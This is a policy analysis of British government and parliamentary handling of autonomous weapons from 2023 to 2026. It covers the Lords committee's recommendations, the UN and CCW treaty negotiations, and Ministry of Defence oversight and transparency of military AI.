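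That reads too much into it, because an instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of practice. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the press notice issued with the report, the outcome could be "a legally binding treaty or non-binding measures" clarifying how IHL applies. In a passage of the report quoted in Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*, the committee likewise noted that "each approach has its advocates" and treated speed as more important than the form of the outcome. The sentence about prohibition is not necessarily a call for new law either, because using a weapon in breach of IHL is already illegal.

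The committee did agree with the campaigners on leadership. Drone Wars UK reported that the committee found the government's insistence on the CCW "surprising", given the lack of results there, and repeated Walker's warning against leaving international law to others.

The UK campaign called for a treaty without relying on the committee's recommendation as support for one. It told Computer Weekly that the government must support a treaty that both prohibits and regulates AWS if it was serious about leading global technology regulation. Burt accurately quoted the committee's phrase "effective international instrument", then urged the government to back a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the committee had not proposed.

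The committee's vagueness also made the recommendation easier to answer. The UK Government replied that IHL was sufficient and that the CCW was the best forum. It added that it had just joined other CCW members in asking their expert group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. This let it say it was working towards an instrument while still opposing a treaty.

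### The General Assembly vote of 2023

In June Moyes told the committee that the General Assembly would probably vote that autumn on a resolution about AWS. When Baroness Hodgson asked each witness for a single recommendation to the government, Moyes said it should join the resolution. In September Article 36 urged the committee to press the procurement minister on the subject.

On 4 October UNA-UK and other organisations wrote to the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, asking him to support the resolution and respond to the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 (UNA-UK, *Open Letter*). The Foreign Office replied later that month that it was "considering the resolution seriously" and had discussed the text with its sponsors. In UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks*, the UK campaign called it "incredible and grossly inadequate" that the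 government would not state its position days before the vote. Austria had tabled the resolution, and UNA-UK listed 25 co-sponsors, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands but not Britain.

Britain then voted in favour in early November. The resolution recognised an "urgent need" to address the concerns AWS raise and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, but it did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty.

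Drone Wars UK suggested that pressure from the committee "may well have been an influence" on the vote. The committee's recommendations cannot have influenced it, because the committee published them on 1 December, about a month after the vote. The hearings might have had some effect, since they put the resolution on the public record and ministers knew a report was coming.

But the government had other reasons to vote yes. It had joined about 70 states in a similar statement in 2022, and more than 160 states supported the resolution. A vote against would have isolated Britain, and the resolution committed it to very little. The government would probably have supported the resolution without the inquiry.

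### British policy since 2024

Labour won the general election in July 2024. That month, Minor reminded the government that the new Defence Secretary, John Healey, had promised in 2021 to lead moves at the UN to negotiate arms controls for AI. Minor suggested that, as a first step, ministers stop describing a treaty as a threat to British defence.

In September Keir Starmer, the new Prime Minister, told the General Assembly that countries were deploying military AI "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. A peer asked whether this meant supporting a treaty. The defence minister, Lord Coaker, replied by citing the CCW expert group and its 2023 mandate (Coaker 2024, *Autonomous Weapons*).

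After the February 2025 roundtable, UNA-UK saw "early signs" in Starmer's speech that the British position was shifting. The Parliamentary Human Rights Group's account of the same meeting gives little support for this. It records that the government agreed AWS needed regulation but still thought a binding instrument was unnecessary and preferred an international manual.

Britain showed no sign of a shift later that year either. In May it helped lead a joint statement in New York calling the CCW the international community's best chance of an outcome. In September, 42 states declared the expert group's draft text ready for negotiation in the CCW. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members signed, but Britain did not, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The non-profit accused Britain of using its support for the Geneva talks to stifle discussion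 in New York, then staying silent when the Geneva talks were ready to advance.

This is stronger evidence against the government than its earlier refusal to leave the CCW. The 42 states proposed negotiating in Britain's preferred forum, under the consensus rule that Britain valued. Their text did not even include the ban on targeting people that Article 36 wanted. Britain would have kept its veto if it had signed, but it could no longer have been ambiguous about whether it supported a treaty.

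In November 2025 an MP asked whether Britain would support treaty negotiations in 2027. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty did not answer yes or no. He said the CCW's conclusions would have "the most meaningful impact" because it was inclusive, expert and consensus-based (Doughty, 2025, *Autonomous Weapons*). Peers kept raising the subject in 2026. On 5 June Baroness Helic, a Conservative, pressed the government on what it was doing to build international controls, according to UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns*.

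### The November 2026 Review Conference

By September 2026, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating from the expert group's text. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership. Opposition was stronger among the states most involved in the talks. Of the 26 states, including Britain, that spoke most often in March, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

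The expert group finished its work that month, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described its final report as "significantly watered down". In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, a separate agreement under the convention. Britain was not a sponsor. The plan allowed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

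The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described how the proposal's supporters then weakened it in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying that it would be binding. Russia still objected. By half past three the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

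States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status they had not settled. This went slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the global campaign, said that delaying a binding agreement put civilians at risk.

Løvold held Russia and the United States responsible and did not mention Britain. No known British statement supports or opposes the protocol, so it is unclear whether the government had moved towards negotiations or was content to let others block them.

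So far the outcome supports Minor's 2023 prediction about the CCW. Moyes was more optimistic and told the committee he expected a legal instrument within three to five years, a period that ends in 2028. Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. If they do, Britain will have to decide whether to join negotiations in which it may not have a veto.

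## Scrutiny of the Ministry of Defence and the campaigners' overall verdicts

Without a treaty on AWS, Britain decides for itself how to check that its weapons comply with the law, and the MoD does most of the checking. The campaigners wanted outsiders to see more of this work, and some wanted them to do part of it.

### What the campaigners wanted checked, and by whom

In *UK Stop Killer Robots*, UNA-UK's 2022 analysis of ministers' answers to peers, the UK campaign complained that Article 36 weapons reviews are "not transparent". It accepted that the reviews were necessary, but wanted independent scrutiny, including by Parliament, of where the Ministry of Defence drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. It also asked what would hold the ministry to account besides the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it presumed could only advise. The ministry says the panel has no decision-making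 authority and is not a formal board.

Article 36 called for open consultation on policy. Burt wanted an Artificial Intelligence Act with no military exemption, and a regulator with "real teeth", at arm's length from government, that would cover every sector, including the armed forces. Burt cited the European Union's AI Act, then in draft. Burt's proposal went further than the final EU Act, which exempts military systems.

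Burt also claimed that the MoD's internal regulators have lower standards and are less transparent than civilian ones, but gave the committee no examples. The further claim that they are not independent needs less proof, because they are part of the ministry they regulate.

Another objection concerned the ministry's safety test, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". In effect, a risk can remain if removing it would cost far more than it is worth, which is difficult to calculate for a new kind of weapon with no safety record. Burt proposed a stricter, precautionary standard for high-risk military AI, which the ministry could relax as it gained confidence in a system.

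### What the committee asked for and what the government replied

The committee agreed that the ministry was too closed. The MoD had claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee wrote, "we have not found this yet to be the case". Drone Wars UK reported that the committee also saw "no sign of a move towards democratisation of this debate".

However, it did not propose an AI Act or a new regulator. The closest it came was recommendation 29, on procurement, which included regular independent audits of AI. Its other remedies mostly required the ministry to publish more and explain itself to more people.

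The table sorts the UK Government's replies by what it promised in February 2024, regardless of what happened later. "Accepted" means it promised a specific step, and "already done" means it said existing practice was enough. "Deferred" means it promised only to explore the idea, and "refused" means it declined. Where the government answered parts of a recommendation differently, those parts have separate rows.

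| What the committee recommended | What the government replied | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Publish annual spending on defence AI (2) | AI is usually part of a bigger programme, so its cost is hard to isolate. The ministry is exploring "medium-term solutions". | Deferred |
| Appoint an independent committee to overhaul AI procurement, including regular audits (29) | It will examine options for outside expertise, potentially including an independent body. | Deferred |
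| Publish the ethics panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes (32) | It will do so shortly. | Accepted |
| Publish an annual transparency report on the panel (32) | It is examining options for regular reporting. | Deferred |
| Expand the panel's remit to cover AWS and the use of ethical principles in armed conflict (33) | The terms of reference already cover both. | Already done |
| Give Parliament enough time and information to scrutinise AI policy (34) | The ministry was open with the committee and will go on sharing suitable information. | Already done |
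| Engage with the public on AI-enabled AWS (35) | It hears outside views through the panel, public events, academics and civil society. | Already done |
| The same, if engagement means consulting the public at large (35) | This is "not widespread practice within Defence". | Refused |
| Put ethics at the heart of policy (35) | It will publish detailed rules on applying its ethical principles in early 2024. | Accepted |

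Only one response counts as a refusal, and that is a matter of judgement, because the government described its usual practice without openly rejecting the recommendation. It said that defence work limits how far it can consult outsiders, but a ministry can keep particular weapons secret and still ask people what they think of machines choosing targets. In the April 2024 debate on the report (Parallel Parliament, 2024), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond pointed to the Warnock commission, which had engaged the public on in vitro fertilisation, another technology that had once sounded like science fiction.

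The reply about the panel's remit is also weaker than it looks. The terms of reference cover "principles, policies and frameworks", but the committee wanted the panel to examine how those principles work in war. In the same paragraph, the government said it was still considering how far independent experts could look at sensitive cases. The panel could therefore be allowed to discuss a weapon without having the classified information it needs to say anything useful about it.

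On Parliament's role, the committee had warned that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". The government promised to share information on classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms", which it did not name. Lord Lisvane complained in the debate that the government had accepted the principle without showing how accountability would work.

### What the ministry delivered

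The ministry became much more open about the ethics panel, whose very existence it had at first kept quiet. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record a plan to disclose the panel's existence at an undetermined future date. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023) reports that the ministry was still refusing to publish minutes in August 2023, although independent members had repeatedly asked it to be open. Drone Wars UK obtained papers through a freedom of information request and published them itself.

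Less than four weeks later, the panel's chair said the ministry wanted to publish minutes proactively, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The committee published its report two and a half months after that, so the government later accepted a recommendation to do something it already planned. By the April 2024 debate, the minutes of all six meetings were online, along with the panel's membership and terms of reference. In February 2025 the chair described publication as routine, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2025).

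The published papers also show the panel's weaknesses. In 2021 the ministry intended it to settle into quarterly meetings, which would have meant roughly 20 by the end of 2025, but the meeting on 3 December 2025 was only the eleventh, and the first since February. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that members asked to meet more often and that the ministry had yet to confirm the future chair. Moyes attended, but the minutes do not attribute members' remarks, so outsiders cannot tell what he contributed. The panel is also not independent of the people it advises, because a senior official chairs it and the unit responsible for the ministry's AI policy is its secretariat.

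The promised rules, "Dependable AI in Defence", were due in early 2024, but in the debate that April the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, was still promising to publish them that year. The ministry published them later that year as Joint Service Publication 936. They require each part of the defence establishment to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and to support its ethical assurances with auditable evidence. *Defence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Pollard, 2025), added that AI systems bought from outside must meet the same standards.

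The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises the senior officers' first annual statements. In it, the ministry admitted that its implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage" and that its biggest challenge was finding enough qualified staff. This was fairly candid, but the summary does not discuss individual weapons, and the officers were assessing their own organisations. It is also not the report on the ethics panel's advice that the committee had requested. The ministry writes the rules, applies them and can change them without asking Parliament, whereas Burt's proposed regulator would have been outside this system.

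Two months after the government had called authoritative spending totals "extremely challenging", Minto gave the Lords some figures. Spending on research specifically on AI had tripled in three years to more than £54 million a year, and totalled £115 million over the period. He thought spending on other activities involving AI was probably about £400 million.

By 2026 the ministry was planning to invest over £200 million in AI capabilities and £1.8 billion in a "digital targeting web", a network linking sensors to weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*. General Sir Richard Barrons, an author of the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, told MPs that nobody could manage the web without AI. Counting the whole web as AI would raise the total about tenfold. This supports the ministry's argument that AI is hard to price, but it also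 means that Parliament can learn little from a headline figure unless the ministry explains what it has counted. These one-off sums also do not show how spending changes from year to year.

### Oversight in 2026

The ministry's priority in 2026 was to adopt AI quickly. In June the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the department's most senior leaders told staff that Britain must do so faster than its adversaries. In their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), they promised a new strategic approach and, as the last of 11 actions under "People and Culture", the development of a legal and ethical framework for AI. The ministry already had its 2022 principles and its 2024 rules, however.

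The same letter announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. It has £100 million and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. The ministry's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* states that the taskforce is also exempt from "standard financial and procedural controls". That exemption cannot lawfully extend to weapons reviews, which the 1977 protocol requires, but it removes some ordinary checks on how the taskforce spends money and runs projects.

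It is unclear whether the ethics panel still exists. In the autumn, Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reported that the ministry had replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group, "experts apparently being preferred to ethics". The ministry's page still describes the panel in the present tense and mentions no successor. If the report is accurate, the ministry has abolished the panel, whose openness was the clearest improvement since the inquiry.

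Outsiders still have to piece together what the armed forces are building. Drone Wars UK compiled a list of 26 important military AI programmes, which it believed was the first of its kind, and said the Ministry of Defence would not give details of three of the RAF programmes listed. Scrutiny may also be becoming more important, because Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets.

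### Drone Wars UK's verdicts

Drone Wars UK assessed both the committee's report and the government's response at length, speaking for itself, not the coalition. The UK campaign's press comments on the report and Minor's later criticism of the response were about the treaty, not either document as a whole.

Drone Wars UK thought "proceed with caution" was a fair summary of the committee's recommendations. It considered the members part of the political and military establishment and had never expected them to call for an end to the development of AI-enabled weapons. Some members, it thought, seemed to struggle with the technology. It saw much of the report as a road map for putting AI into weapons and winning public support for doing so. But it praised the committee for doubting the claimed benefits of AWS and for proposing safeguards, including changes to the ethics panel that Drone Wars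 UK had long wanted. It expected the government to find the recommendations difficult to sidestep because of the members' standing.

Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* called the government's February 2024 response "a public relations document" intended to sell existing policy to the media and the public. It argued that ministers had welcomed recommendations that suited their plans, such as better data and faster procurement, and rejected the more substantial challenges. It also criticised them for consulting experts who mostly agreed with them, and for working abroad with "likeminded nations" instead of trying to persuade adversaries. It noted that ministers promised to hold unethical users of military AI to account while supporting Israel, which was reportedly using machine learning to identify targets in Gaza.

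The organisation welcomed the forthcoming rules on dependable AI and the government's acceptance that new systems need rigorous testing. But it did not mention the promise to publish the panel's minutes, a promise the ministry kept within two months. Publishing the minutes hardly changes what weapons Britain builds, but it gave critics information they had previously needed a freedom of information request to get. The label "public relations" is therefore too sweeping, though the complaint that the response contained little new is largely fair, since even the promise about the minutes repeated an existing plan.

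The government said the committee's message "mirrors the MoD's approach to AI adoption". That is hard to reconcile with the committee's finding that the ministry's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". Few ministries would reject a call for caution, so agreeing with the report's title was easier than answering that criticism.

### The Lords debate of April 2024

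The peers who had written the report disagreed on how cautious to be. Lord Lisvane gave the response "two cheers", welcoming six points, including the review of the ethics panel. Lord Clement-Jones wanted more restraint and complained that Britain had still not endorsed limits on the use of AWS. He argued that drones and AI targeting in recent wars made regulation urgent, and asked the minister to explain how new international law could threaten British defence.

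Lord Houghton, who declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI, by contrast asked for an assurance that "undue caution" would not hold back progress. He said Britain "would be mad not to proceed" with ways to exploit autonomy, and called some of the expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers". Lord Hamilton said he had not understood why the committee heard from so many people from Stop Killer Robots. He had feared that the committee would want to regulate military AI out of existence, and was relieved that it had not.

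Both sides could find support in the report. The Bishop of Newcastle noted that it advised proceeding with caution, "but it does say 'proceed'". Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who was not one of its authors, preferred that the Royal Navy "proceed with speed". He also opposed publishing annual AI spending because he thought AI would become impossible to separate from the ministry's other purchases.

Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, called the government's reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He said he had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date and that the government had ignored the request. However, the committee's 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations do not include such a request. He asked the minister to suggest how Parliament could keep the subject under review, but the Earl of Minto, who spoke last for the government, did not propose a way to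 do so.
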